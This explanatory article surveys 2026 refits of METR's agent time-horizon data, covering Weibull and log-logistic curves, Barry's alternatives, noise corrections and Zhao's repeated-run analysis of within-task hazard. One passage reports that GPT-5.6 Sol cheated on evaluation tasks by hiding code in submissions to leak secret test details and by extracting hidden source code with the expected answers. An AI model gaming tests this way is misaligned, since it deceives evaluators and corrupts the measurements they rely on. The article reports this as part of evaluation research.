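If the hardest-subtask model is right, someone with a month-long task should run the agent repeatedly and keep a successful result, provided that results are easy to check. Under the mixture model, repeated attempts at a typical task are wasted, and the gains come from choosing suitable tasks. Ord noted in 2023 that repeated experiments on one object would distinguish a mixed population from objects that really become more robust, and researchers ran this kind of comparison with agents in late 2026.

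On tasks as long as the horizon, both mechanisms spread the success rates of individual tasks evenly between 0% and 100%, so an agent with eight runs per task should pass every run on about a ninth of the tasks and fail every run on another ninth. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 passed every run on about a third of the tasks and failed every run on about another third. That range contained only about a dozen tasks, but the result suggests that tasks differ even more than they do in the exponential mixture.

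### Difficulties that appear only in long tasks

Both mechanisms assume that a month-long task differs from a shorter one only in the amount of work. Hilton's model assumes that the number of subtasks, n_T, grows in proportion to task length and that all subtasks come from the same distribution. The mixture assumes that the range of hazards is the same for month-long tasks as for two-hour ones. Neither assumption follows from the fit to METR's data.

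In a reanalysis of METR's results, Hamilton (2026) thought it highly likely that success on two-day tasks is qualitatively different from success on two-hour tasks. The step from two days to a month is larger. A month of ordinary work can involve negotiating with colleagues or revising the goal after poor early results, and METR's task suites contain little of either.

Even a modest amount of new difficulty would change the tail. If the agent always fails some kind of subtask, and that kind turns up at random, on average once in every 58 hours of work, then no task can have a half-life longer than a 40-hour week. In this example, the 50% horizon stays at 12 hours and everything else follows either of the two mechanisms.

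| Task length | Without the new difficulty | With it |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 75% | 77% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 16 hours | 43% | 41% |
| 30 hours | 29% | 23% |
| 167 hours | 6.7% | 0.6% |

Up to 16 hours, the curves stay within about two percentage points of each other, a difference too small for METR's suite to detect. At a month, the success rate on one curve is twelve times lower than on the other. If the new difficulty began only after the first week, it would not affect the measured tasks.

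New features of long tasks could also help the agent, as the easy hours of a newcomer's first month might. Neither mechanism determines which effect is larger, because both take the content of the longer task as given. To apply either mechanism to month-long tasks, a forecaster needs separate evidence that those tasks consist of the same kinds of work as day-long ones.

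## January to June 2026: refits that disagree about the tail

METR publishes the results of its runs, so anyone can fit another curve to the same passes and failures. In the first half of 2026, several people did, and METR tested alternatives of its own. For Claude Opus 4.6, these curves imply success rates of about 3% to 17% on a month-long task. Much of that spread comes from how each curve fits tasks that take people a few minutes.

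### The Weibull curve and Ord's reversal

In January, Gus Hamilton tried the Weibull curve, which survival analysts use when a constant hazard looks too simple. It has a second parameter, κ. Written in terms of the 50% horizon, the curve is

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

With κ = 1 this is Ord's constant-hazard curve. With κ below 1, success on long tasks falls more slowly than the exponential decline of a constant hazard, but eventually faster than any power law. Doubling the task length raises the success probability to the power 2^κ, which is 2 when κ = 1 and about 1.5 when κ = 0.6.

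Hamilton fitted the Weibull and the log-logistic curve to each model's results and compared them with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards fit and penalises extra parameters. Both curves have two parameters, so the criterion favours whichever makes the results more probable. That was the Weibull for 7 language models and the log-logistic for the other 7. A joint fit of all the models slightly favoured the log-logistic. Hamilton reran the analysis on 3 February, after METR released new data, and found much the same.

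His estimates of κ were below 1 for every model and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models. For the people METR had timed, κ was about 0.37. These values describe averages over many tasks, so they don't by themselves show that an agent's risk of failure falls while it works on one task.

After this result, Ord wrote on 4 February that agents probably do not have a constant hazard, and that his earlier model had been too pessimistic about tasks beyond the 50% horizon and too optimistic about shorter ones. He changed his mind because κ was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have persuaded him, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well as the curve it extends.

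That agreement is weaker evidence than fourteen separate results would be, because all the models attempted tasks from the same collection, with the same recorded lengths. A wrong length or a badly written easy task therefore lowers every κ at once. Ord had expected Claude Opus 4.5 to have a low κ, like the human one, because it had a long 50% horizon but an ordinary 80% horizon. Its κ turned out to be similar to the other models', and he suspected that there was too little data to say much about any individual model.

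For an agent with a 12-hour horizon, a Weibull curve with κ = 0.6 gives a 24% success rate at a week and 3.5% at a month. The month figure is about 500 times what a constant hazard gives and a fifth of what the log-logistic curve gives with β = 0.6. Ord's reversal therefore removes most of the thousandfold gap, and the remaining fivefold gap is between two curves that fit the data almost equally well. The log-logistic fits marginally better, but Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance. He thinks the more important lesson may be that nobody knows which is right. The curves also differ on short tasks, and Ord calculated that the Weibull's 99% horizon is a twentieth of the log-logistic's.

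### METR's eleven alternatives

In March, METR published a note by Alexander Barry, a statistician who works with it, on how far METR's results depend on modelling choices. Barry was mainly concerned with short tasks, where the logistic curve predicts almost certain success but real agents occasionally fail. He fitted eleven models as alternatives to METR's usual curve, and the table groups them by what they change.

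| Alternative | Difference from METR's usual fit |
|---|---|
| Fixed slope | All models share one β |
| Reliability ceiling | Every predicted success rate is multiplied by 0.995, so even trivial tasks fail at least once in 200 runs |
| Beta-binomial with ceiling | Runs of one model on one task share a success rate that can differ from the curve |
| Cauchy sigmoid | The curve approaches 0% and 100% much more slowly |
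| Weibull | Hamilton's curve |
| Least-squares logistic and least-squares Cauchy | The fit minimizes squared error instead of maximizing likelihood |
| Local linear regression, monotone spline, isotonic regression, rolling average | The data set the shape, with no fixed formula |

For Opus 4.6, reasonable alternative curves lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. These two maximum changes may not come from the same curve. If they did, the 50% horizon would be about 7.8 hours and the 80% horizon about 2.3 hours. A logistic fit with those horizons has β = 1.15 and predicts a 3% success rate on month-long tasks.

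To see which curve predicts best, Barry used leave-one-family-out cross-validation. METR's suite has about 80 families of similar tasks. For each model and each family, he refitted each curve without that model's attempts on the family, predicted the missing results and scored the predictions. He left out whole families because an agent that passes one task often passes its near-duplicates, so leaving out single tasks would make prediction too easy.

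The logistic curve with one slope for all models had the lowest error on both of Barry's scores. The Weibull, the local linear regression and most of the other logistic fits had slightly higher errors, about equal to one another, which is consistent with Hamilton's tie. Barry also tried pulling each model's slope part of the way towards the average. Predictions kept improving as he pulled harder, and pulling all the way gives the shared slope.

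Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed this result with 26 AI models. In their tests, the shared slope beat METR's separate slopes on 11 of 12 measures. They also explain that Barry's splines did poorly because he fitted a separate one to each model, and each model has too little data for that. When they fitted one spline for all the models, it predicted better than the shared-slope logistic.

A shared slope matters for the tail because the strongest models had the flattest slopes when each was fitted separately. Barry's shared-slope fit gives Opus 4.6 horizons of roughly 8 hours 20 minutes at 50% and 1 hour 36 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of 0.84 instead of 0.60. This lowers its predicted success rate on month-long tasks from 17% to under 8%. If all models do share a slope, the flattening in Zhao's fits is mostly noise.

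However, better predictions don't prove that the true slopes are equal. Separate slope estimates for each model can be right on average and still predict badly if they rest on too few tasks. The shared slope also draws on many older models, which might not resemble the newest ones. The task families Barry held out contain only tasks of 30 hours or less, so cross-validation scores would be the same for two curves that agree up to 30 hours and differ beyond that.

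### Why failures on easy tasks raise the month figure

METR's fit chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. The penalty for each run is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the curve gave to its result. If the curve predicts 99.9% success on a group of easy tasks and the agent succeeds on 90%, the average penalty is 0.692 per run. Predicting 50% for every run would give almost the same penalty, 0.693, while predicting 90% would give 0.325.

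Avoiding the penalty requires the fit to predict lower success on easy tasks, which it can do only with a shallower slope. That slope also raises predicted success on tasks of many hours. METR's suite has few tasks far beyond a strong agent's horizon, so there are hardly any failures on long tasks to lower the curve there.

Barry demonstrated the effect by counting every task under 15 minutes as solved in Opus 4.6's results and refitting the curve. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, from about 70 minutes to just over two hours.

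The slopes follow from β = ln 4 / ln(h50/h80). Before the change, h50/h80 is 719/70, or 10.3, which gives β = 0.60. After it, taking the 80% horizon as 125 minutes, h50/h80 is 540/125, or 4.3, which gives β = 0.95. Because the 80% horizon is given only as "over 2 hours", this second β could be anywhere between 0.92 and 1.03.

| Task length | Real results (h = 12 hours, β = 0.60) | All tasks under 15 minutes solved (h = 9 hours, β = 0.95) |
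|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 5.6 hours | 61% | 61% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 43% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |
| 40 hours | 33% | 20% |
| 167 hours | 17% | 6% |

If an agent does better on the short tasks and the same on all the others, its predicted success rate on month-long tasks is about a third as high. This makes no sense as a fact about agents, because careless failures on ten-minute tasks are no reason to expect more success on month-long ones.

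The experiment shows that the 17% figure for month-long tasks depends heavily on results from much shorter tasks. The edited data aren't a correction, since the failures did happen. Barry found that the change substantially reduced the 50% horizon only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the suite. Dropping the single-step software actions, which take people less than a minute, changed horizons by under 10%, so the influential failures are probably on tasks that take people between one and fifteen minutes.

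### Easy successes on hard tasks

The long end of the Opus 4.6 fit depends on very few tasks. The model's 50% horizon falls by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, if the fit uses only METR's private tasks. Nearly all of the drop comes from excluding the five eight-hour RE-Bench problems in TH1.1, which are all public.

Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.5, passed four of these problems on 0%, 25%, 25% and 50% of its runs. Opus 4.6 passed the same four on 100%, 100%, 86% and 100%. The fitted curve predicts 56% at eight hours. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and Barry thought the scores looked legitimate. The problems involve optimization, such as improving a training or inference program, and Opus 4.6 seems particularly good at that.

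If so, the results show what Opus 4.6 can do on one kind of eight-hour task, and a month of work may contain little of that kind. Without the public tasks, the two horizons give a β of about 0.65 and an 11% success rate on month-long tasks.

### The penalty and the noise

Until 3 March 2026, METR's code flattened the curves by subtracting β² from the quantity it maximized, a regularization penalty that discourages large coefficients. METR has since weighted the data so heavily that the penalty has no practical effect. This change lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

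To see why a flatter slope gives a strong model a longer horizon, take a task length t₀ at which the data fix the odds of success fairly well, and call those odds o. The log-logistic curve has odds (h/t₀)^β at t₀, and solving for the horizon gives

h = t₀ × o^(1/β)

A smaller β raises h if the odds are above 1 and lowers it if they are below 1, as they would be for a weak model. Barry saw the same pattern when he compared the penalized and corrected fits.

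The horizon is sensitive to β because the formula uses 1/β as an exponent. The curve for Opus 4.6 gives odds of 10, or a 91% success rate, on 15-minute tasks. With β = 0.595, the formula gives a horizon of 15 × 47.9 minutes, or 12 hours. If β is 5% smaller and the odds at 15 minutes stay the same, the horizon rises to 14.7 hours.

Errors in the task lengths probably have the same flattening effect. Barry estimated the size of these errors from tasks that several people had completed and tasks with both an expert estimate and measured times. To apply SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), he added random errors of known size to the task lengths, refitted the curve 200 times at each size, and recorded how the horizons changed as the errors grew. Extending that trend back to zero error gives corrected estimates of the horizons.

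For the standard logistic fit to Opus 4.6, removing the noise lowered the 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised the 80% horizon by 9%, to 1 hour 16 minutes. The slope became about 0.77. With the shared slope, it lowered the 50% horizon by only 6%, and the two methods then nearly agreed.

The table sets these fits side by side, without the Weibull, whose tail is not a power law.

| Fit to Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | β | Success at 40 hours | Success at 167 hours |
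|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's logistic | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min | 0.60 | 33% | 17% |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 51 min | 0.65 | 25% | 11% |
| Logistic, noise removed | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min | 0.77 | 22% | 8% |
| Shared slope | 8 h 20 min | 1 h 36 min | 0.84 | 21% | 8% |
| Shared slope, noise removed | 7 h 51 min | 1 h 30 min | 0.84 | 20% | 7% |
| Tasks under 15 minutes solved | 9 h | just over 2 h | 0.95 | 20% | 6% |
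| Private tasks only, noise removed | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min | 0.84 | 16% | 5% |

METR's published curve gives the highest rate in each of the last two columns. Every adjustment lowers the month figure by a factor of 1.5 to 3.3. None comes close to the constant-hazard rate, as expected, since they all keep the log-logistic shape.

The noise adjustment is the least certain of these. Adding errors of about the size Barry thinks the data already contain sometimes left the 50% horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. He could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0 to 60%. In his simpler check, which capped task lengths at eight hours, recent models' 50% horizons fell by only 10 to 15%.

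A Bayesian refit in the LessWrong post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* goes in the opposite direction. It gives each task its own difficulty, scattered around the value its length predicts, and averages over the scatter to get the success rate on a random task. A commenter from METR compared the refit's 80% horizon of 5 minutes with METR's 42 minutes, apparently for Opus 4.5.

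Both curves are symmetric on a logarithmic axis, so each curve's 50% and 80% horizons determine the task length at which success falls to 20%. With METR's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, METR's curve reaches 20% at about 33 hours, while the Bayesian refit would reach it at about 280 hours, well over a month of full-time work.

Barry replied that his own Bayesian model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent leading models, which points to a steeper curve and a lower tail. He suspected that his model and the post's differed because of the tasks that nobody had timed. The post treats the error in those tasks' estimated lengths as real variation in difficulty, while he had defined horizons using only tasks with measured human times. Most of the longest tasks have no measured times, so this choice has its largest effect on the tasks that most affect the month figure.

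### Horizons at the edge of the suite

By February, METR considered TH1.1 nearly saturated and wrote in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) that stronger models would require longer tasks. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that exceeded what the suite could measure, so the result came with the warning about readings above 16 hours. Estimating the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time requires tasks both shorter and longer than that, and TH1.1 has few above 16 hours.

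A horizon of exactly 16 hours would give a 20% success rate on month-long tasks with β = 0.6 and 9% with β = 1. These figures are hardly more informative than those for Opus 4.6, because the new model's results don't constrain β at long task lengths.

In June, METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got three very different horizons, depending on how it counted attempts in which the model cheated. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one case it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a task's secret tests, and in another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

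| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | – |

With a slope of 0.6, these horizons would give success rates of about 17%, 37% and at least 57% on month-long tasks. METR considers none of the three a robust measurement. Based on other benchmark results and the long-term trend, it believed the model was not significantly better at software and research tasks than other leading models.

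The upper bound of 11,400 hours is 5.7 years of full-time work, while the longest task in the suite takes 30 hours. METR computes its intervals by bootstrapping. It randomly draws task families with replacement, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve to each draw. The interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the resulting horizons, so one draw in forty gave a horizon of at least 11,400 hours.

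When METR discarded the cheating attempts, several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. Some draws would then contain very few failures on long tasks. If the agent succeeds on most tasks at every length, o is well above 1, and the horizon h = t₀ × o^(1/β) grows without limit as β approaches zero.

Suppose that every draw gives the agent an 80% success rate on eight-hour tasks, or odds of 4. The table shows the slopes that would produce METR's estimate and the two ends of its interval.

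| 50% horizon | β | Success at 30 hours | Success at 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 hours | 2.9 | 8% | 0.07% |
| 71 hours | 0.64 | 63% | 37% |
| 11,400 hours | 0.19 | 76% | 69% |

The horizons in the last two rows differ by a factor of 160, but the success rates at 30 hours differ by only 13 percentage points. With ten tasks of that length, the standard error is about 15 points, so the data can't distinguish the two rows. The actual draws also vary in their success rate at eight hours. If that rate is 90% instead of 80%, a slope of 0.30 is enough to give a horizon of 11,400 hours.

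The upper bound is therefore weak evidence about whether GPT-5.6 Sol could complete a project lasting years. When a straight line in log odds is almost flat, it crosses 50% at a very long task length, and small changes in its slope move the crossing enormously. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* suspected that, for forecasting, it makes more sense to extrapolate the horizon than the noisy slope, although a slope that keeps getting shallower does suggest how the horizon could become infinite by a particular date.

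### Kwa's defence of the trend

In January, Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's 2025 study, published a list of its limitations. He thought people overstated the precision of the measurements. METR's interval for Opus 4.5's horizon was 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and he said he had no idea whether the true value was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. He still stood by the study's main result. He wrote that what mattered most was how fast horizons had grown over the years and when they would reach a month if the growth continued, and that the exact horizon of any one model mattered much less.

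The growth rate does not depend much on the logistic curve. In the discussion of *how to game the metr plot*, a METR employee replaced the logistic with a straight line in log task length, a fit the employee called silly, and the horizons still grew exponentially. Another commenter estimated success at each length only from tasks of similar length, which widened the confidence intervals somewhat but left the overall trend similar. The original poster had suspected that the logistic assumption produced the trend, but said after these replies that it probably did not matter.

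Horizons have grown from 2 seconds to 12 hours since 2019, which is more than 14 doublings. Barry's reasonable alternatives for Opus 4.6 differ by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon, or 0.6 of a doubling. An error of that size barely changes the slope of a trend line that spans 14 doublings.

Changing the curve matters more for the recent pace, because it affects the newest models most. Lowering only the latest horizons makes progress since 2024 look slower. Kwa also relayed his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that METR could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025, since most of the longer tasks have no measured human times.

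But the trend in the 50% horizon doesn't determine how well a given model does on longer tasks, as Barry's experiment on Opus 4.6 shows. The refit reduces the horizon from 12 to 9 hours, which delays the date when horizons reach 167 hours by 0.4 of a doubling, or less than two months if they double every four months. It also divides the estimated current success rate on month-long tasks by three. The choice of curve therefore has little effect on forecasts of when agents will complete half of all month-long tasks, but it matters to someone deciding whether to give an agent such a task now.

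Kwa was wary of interpreting horizons of months or years. METR's tasks were self-contained and none involved repeated human interaction, while most month-long human work requires collaboration. He wrote that if a model had a three-year horizon, it would be unclear whether it could replace a person who gets normal feedback from a manager or one who works entirely alone.

He also estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks at each length, nearly all of them free of faults. Measuring a success rate of about 1% at the other end of the curve would take a similar number.

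### Longer tasks since November

In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues added much longer tasks, which address the main weakness of the 2026 refits. If agents fail some tasks well beyond their horizons, those failures limit how shallow the fitted slope can become, and results on ten-minute tasks influence it less.

Agents did worse on the more open-ended work in the update. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The gains in coding and mathematics came partly from reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards successful attempts and works best when a program can check the answer.

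This matters for month-long tasks because projects of that length are more likely to include decisions that no program can check. Suppose an agent always fails on a third of month-long projects because they depend on such decisions, and matches a fitted curve's prediction on the rest. Its actual success rate would then be 11% where the curve predicts 17%, and 4% where it predicts 6%. Fitting the curve more accurately to checkable tasks would not reveal the difference.

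## October and November 2026: repeated runs and what the tail says about a single task

A fitted tail gives the average success rate on tasks of a given length. But someone with a particular month-long task needs to know whether the agent has a modest chance on every such task, or a very good chance on a few and almost none on the rest. In February, Ord concluded from the shape of the curve that an agent's hazard falls as a task goes on. In November, Zhao showed that the curve can't support this conclusion, because very different kinds of failure produce the same average. Repeated runs of the same task carry some of the missing information, and METR's public data already included such runs.

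### One curve, three kinds of hazard

Zhao writes the chance that an agent passes a particular task as

p = exp(−Z (t/h)^k)

Each task has its own Z, which is large for tasks that suit the agent badly. The exponent k is the same for all tasks and describes how the hazard changes during the work. If k = 1, the hazard on each task is constant. If k = 0.8, the hazard in the 160th hour is 57% of the hazard in the 10th. If k = 2, it is 16 times as high. The success curve S(t) is the average of p over all tasks of length t.

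An agent with h = 12 hours and β = 0.8 has a slope close to those fitted to many 2025 models. Zhao proved that a log-logistic curve with slope β can come from any k that is at least β, given a suitable distribution of Z, but not from any smaller k. This agent's curve could therefore come from a hazard that falls within every task (k = 0.8), stays constant (k = 1) or rises steeply (k = 2). When k = 0.8, Z has an exponential distribution. For larger k, Z must vary more, with more tasks that are very easy for the agent and more that are very hard.

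The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon determines which case applies. If it is a quarter or less, as METR's revised paper reports, β is at most 1 and the hazard could be rising, constant or falling. Only a β above 1 rules out constant and falling hazards.

The same holds for the Weibull curve, where a κ below 1 shows only that k is at least κ. Zhao simulated an agent with a constant hazard on each task and tasks that varied widely in difficulty, then fitted a Weibull curve to single runs. The fit gave κ = 0.53, lower than the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton found for leading models, even though the hazard never fell on any simulated task.

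### Two runs of the same task

Suppose the agent attempts a task twice, with the same chance p each time. The chance that both runs succeed is p², and

p² = exp(−2Z (t/h)^k) = exp(−Z (2^(1/k) t/h)^k)

The last expression is the chance of passing a single run on a task that is 2^(1/k) times as long and has the same Z. Averaging over tasks then gives

chance that two runs both succeed = S(2^(1/k) t)

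The curve for two successes is therefore the ordinary curve shifted left by 1/k doublings of task length. Under constant hazards the shift is exactly one doubling, because two month-long runs expose the agent to as much risk as one two-month run. The shift is larger if the hazard falls over time, because the later hours of a long task are safer and it takes more of them to match the risk of a second run, and smaller if the hazard rises.

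For the example agent, a month is 13.9 horizons, so (t/h)^β is 8.2 and S is 1/9.2, or 10.8%. With constant hazards, the chance of succeeding twice on the same month-long task is S(334 hours), which is 1/(1 + 1.74 × 8.2), or 6.5%. An agent that succeeds once therefore has a 60% chance of succeeding again on that task (6.5% / 10.8%). If every month-long task were equally hard, the second run would have only a 10.8% chance.

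| Task length | One run | Second run after a success, k = 0.8 | k = 1 | k = 2 | All tasks equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 50% | 67% | 73% | 86% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 28% | 58% | 65% | 81% | 28% |
| 167 hours | 10.8% | 53% | 60% | 78% | 10.8% |

For very long tasks, the chance of repeating a success approaches 2^(−β/k). Since k is at least β, this chance never falls below one half, no matter how long the task is or how low the average success rate is.

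METR's usual handful of runs per task is enough to estimate the two-run curve. If an agent passes 6 of 8 runs, then 30 of the 56 ordered pairs of different runs are double successes, or 54%. The average of these rates over tasks shows how alike repeated runs are. An agent that passes one task 8 times out of 8 and fails another 8 times out of 8 has a 50% success rate and a 50% rate of double successes. An agent that passes each task 4 times out of 8 has the same success rate but only 21% double successes.

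### A few dependable tasks among many hopeless ones

The average is 10.8%, but success rates vary widely between tasks. The table below gives the share of month-long tasks in each range of success rates, calculated from the distributions of Z that Zhao's result requires.

| Hazard within a task | Average success | Tasks above 90% | Tasks above 50% | Tasks below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling, k = 0.8 | 10.8% | 1.3% | 8% | 57% |
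| Constant, k = 1 | 10.8% | 2.1% | 9% | 66% |
| Rising, k = 2 | 10.8% | 5.3% | 11% | 79% |

Under constant hazards, the 9% of tasks on which the agent succeeds more than half the time account for nearly two thirds of its successes. The median month-long task has a success rate of about 0.013%.

After one success, the next run of the same month-long task succeeds 60% of the time, and after two successes, 74%. After one failure, it succeeds only 4.8% of the time, less than half the 10.8% average. An organisation could therefore learn a good deal about a recurring month-long job from one or two trials, but for a one-off project of that length it can rely only on the average.

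Reliability on short tasks depends even more on the choice of k. The example agent succeeds on 88% of one-hour tasks whether the hazard falls, stays constant or rises with k = 2. But the share of one-hour tasks that it passes at least 99% of the time is 7% if the hazard falls, 18% if it is constant and 60% if it rises. This matters to anyone who wants to hand over routine jobs without checking them.

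Pranay Mahendrakar made the general point in an October 2026 preprint, *Three hazards under one horizon*. According to Zhao's summary, Mahendrakar argues that the constant-hazard, step-by-step and log-logistic accounts describe different levels of the same data, and recommends that evaluators publish the distribution of success rates over individual tasks. According to the preprint's subtitle, the trend in 50% horizons hardly depends on which account is right, but "every high-reliability forecast does". The claim about 50% horizons agrees with refits of METR's data from earlier in the year. The one-hour example supports the claim about high-reliability forecasts, except that the 99% horizon, as METR would define it, is an average over tasks and is the same for all three values of k. The number of tasks the agent can do dependably differs between them.

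### What METR's runs show

Repeated runs of the same task tend to have the same outcome. Nguyen and Fithian took every pairing of an AI with a task in TH1.1 and counted how often its runs all passed or all failed. This happened for 83% of the pairings, compared with the 60% or so that would be expected if the success rate depended only on the AI and the task's length.

Zhao used this agreement to estimate k from both of METR's public releases, TH1.0 (41,629 runs) and TH1.1 (24,008 runs). He fitted a logistic curve to the single-run success rates and a second curve with the same slope to the rates of double success, then measured the horizontal distance between them in doublings of task length. He computed intervals by refitting the curves to 1,000 random draws of task families. He classed models with horizons of at least 100 minutes as frontier models, five in TH1.0 and ten in TH1.1.

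A distance above one would mean a falling hazard. In several hundred variations of the analysis, with different task sets, weights and models, he found no 95% interval entirely above one. He describes this as a failure to detect a falling hazard, which is weaker than evidence that the hazard doesn't fall. Still, the result removes the support Ord's February conclusion seemed to have.

For frontier models, the distances were mostly well below one. The table shows estimates that use only pairs of runs from different batches, which METR started at least an hour apart. Zhao could calculate these estimates for all five frontier models on TH1.0 and for five of the ten on TH1.1.

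| Model | Distance on TH1.0 (95% interval) | Distance on TH1.1 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.38 (0.20 to 0.76) | – |
| o3 | 0.39 (0.17 to 0.76) | 0.46 (0.21 to 0.88) |
| GPT-5 | 0.30 (0.12 to 0.54) | 0.45 (0.23 to 0.82) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 (0.16 to 0.79) | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.24 (0.03 to 0.61) | – |
| Claude 4 Opus | – | 0.67 (0.37 to 1.19) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | – | 0.52 (0.27 to 0.97) |
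| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 0.57 (0.28 to 1.05) |

On TH1.0, all five intervals are below 1, which suggests a hazard that rises within a task. The single-run curves for o3 and GPT-5 already suggested this, since their slopes on TH1.0 are a little above 1. On TH1.1, three of the five intervals are below 1.

The TH1.1 result also depends on how METR determined task lengths. With all tasks and all pairs of runs, nine of the ten frontier models have intervals below one, but none do with only the tasks that people were timed on. The median distance over all the TH1.1 models Zhao could analyse, including weaker ones, was 0.66 with all tasks, 0.78 with timed tasks and 0.98 with tasks whose length an expert had estimated. He suggests errors in the human times and the changing mix of tasks as possible reasons, but could not establish either.

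A different calculation from the same runs gives a similar result. Zhao reports that Alfredo Agustín Merlet Echavarría measured the task length at which an agent has an even chance of succeeding four times in a row. Averaged over models, it was 2.33 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon on TH1.0 and 2.39 times shorter on TH1.1. If every task had a constant hazard, it would be four times shorter. The measured ratios correspond to distances of 0.61 and 0.63.

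These results count against both mechanisms from 2025, at least in their simplest forms. Hilton's hardest-subtask model, with new draws for the agent on each run, and a mixture of constant hazards with β = 1 both predict that an agent that succeeds on a task as long as its horizon will succeed again 67% of the time. Zhao's estimates for GPT-5 on TH1.0 imply 88%, or between 80% and 95% over the interval for the distance.

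For Claude Opus 4.6, Zhao's single-run fit gives a 16% success rate on month-long tasks. If the distance is 0.53, his estimate from all pairs of runs, the agent would repeat a success on a month-long task about 83% of the time. Across the interval for the distance, this repeat rate ranges from 71% to 90%. Both rates are extrapolated from tasks of at most 30 hours, so they depend on the shape of the tail, but the repeat rate varies much less between the plausible curves than the average success rate does.

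### A rising hazard or a loose yardstick

Zhao's inference needs several assumptions that he says the data can't verify. One is that runs of a task are independent given the task's difficulty. If runs launched together shared a fault in the computing environment, for example, they would fail together and make the task look very hard. This would make the distance too small and make the hazard appear to rise.

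Zhao checked by comparing pairs from the same batch with pairs from different batches, and found almost no extra agreement within batches. But in simulations with a real excess correlation of 0.1, the test detected it only 5 to 13% of the time. Overturning the result for a TH1.0 frontier model would take a much larger correlation, between 0.57 and 0.77. The test was too imprecise to exclude even that for this group, so Zhao relies on the different-batch pairs there. Those pairs don't help if the shared cause persists across batches.

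Another assumption is that tasks of every length have the same distribution of Z. If METR's eight-hour tasks include more of the kinds of work that agents either always or never manage, the distance could be larger or smaller than 1/k. Zhao also tested the model with three runs instead of two. The two distances should give the same k, but the estimates differed significantly for 5 of 20 models on TH1.1 and 3 of 31 on TH1.0, somewhat more than the one or two per suite expected by chance.

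Errors in the human times probably have the opposite effect. If the recorded lengths scatter randomly around the true ones, the estimated distance is too large, which would hide a rising hazard. When Zhao applied a correction based on METR's noise estimates, the median distance for frontier models fell from 0.39 to 0.34 on TH1.0 and from 0.52 to 0.43 on TH1.1. He presents the correction as exploratory, because a different kind of error would make it unnecessary.

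The conclusion doesn't depend much on the formula for p. Zhao shows that the distance is at least one if the average hazard up to a given point never rises with task length, whatever the hazard's exact shape. The conclusion does assume that the single-run curve is log-logistic. When he dropped that assumption, the intervals became too wide to be useful.

Even if all of this holds, a k above 1 could mean two things. Mistakes may pile up during a task, making an agent more likely to fail on its third day than on its first. Alternatively, tasks that take people longer may be harder for agents by more than the extra time suggests, in which case the agent could be as likely to fail in the first hour as in the last. METR's data don't include the same task at different lengths, so they can't distinguish between these explanations. Interpreting k as a hazard assumes that a 20-hour task behaves like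 the first 20 hours of a 40-hour task.

Zhao proposes a direct experiment in which evaluators run agents repeatedly on the first part of a task, then on progressively longer parts of the same task. They could also insert an error partway through and see whether the agent recovers. If agents fail month-long projects because mistakes pile up, having someone check the work every week should help a lot. Weekly checks would mostly just reveal the failure sooner if the project was the wrong kind for the agent.

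### The spread of difficulty at equal length

In *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, Jonas Moss had already used a Bayesian refit to estimate how much tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. He estimated that a sizeable share of tasks are as hard for AI models as an average task 22 times as long.

Moss distinguishes the typical 80% horizon, which applies to a task of average difficulty for its length, from the marginal one, which applies to a task picked at random. The two are equal at 50% success but differ at 80%, because hard tasks at a given length lower the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, he estimated a typical 80% horizon of 21.1 minutes and a marginal one of 0.8 minutes, with METR's published figure of 15 minutes in between. Beyond the 50% horizon, easy tasks raise the average more than hard ones lower it, which is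 why the example agent's average success rate on month-long tasks is so far above its median.

Moss initially thought that METR's fit described the typical task. In the comments, a METR researcher pointed out that the fit uses every run on every task of a given length, so it should come closer to the marginal curve. Moss accepted that he had been wrong but doubted that METR's curve was quite marginal, since METR never explicitly averages over a spread of difficulty.

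The distinction also affects forecasts. Moss extrapolated the trend with three growth curves to estimate when models would reach 80% success on month-long tasks. The estimated date was 11 to 20 months later for a random task than for a typical one, depending on the curve.

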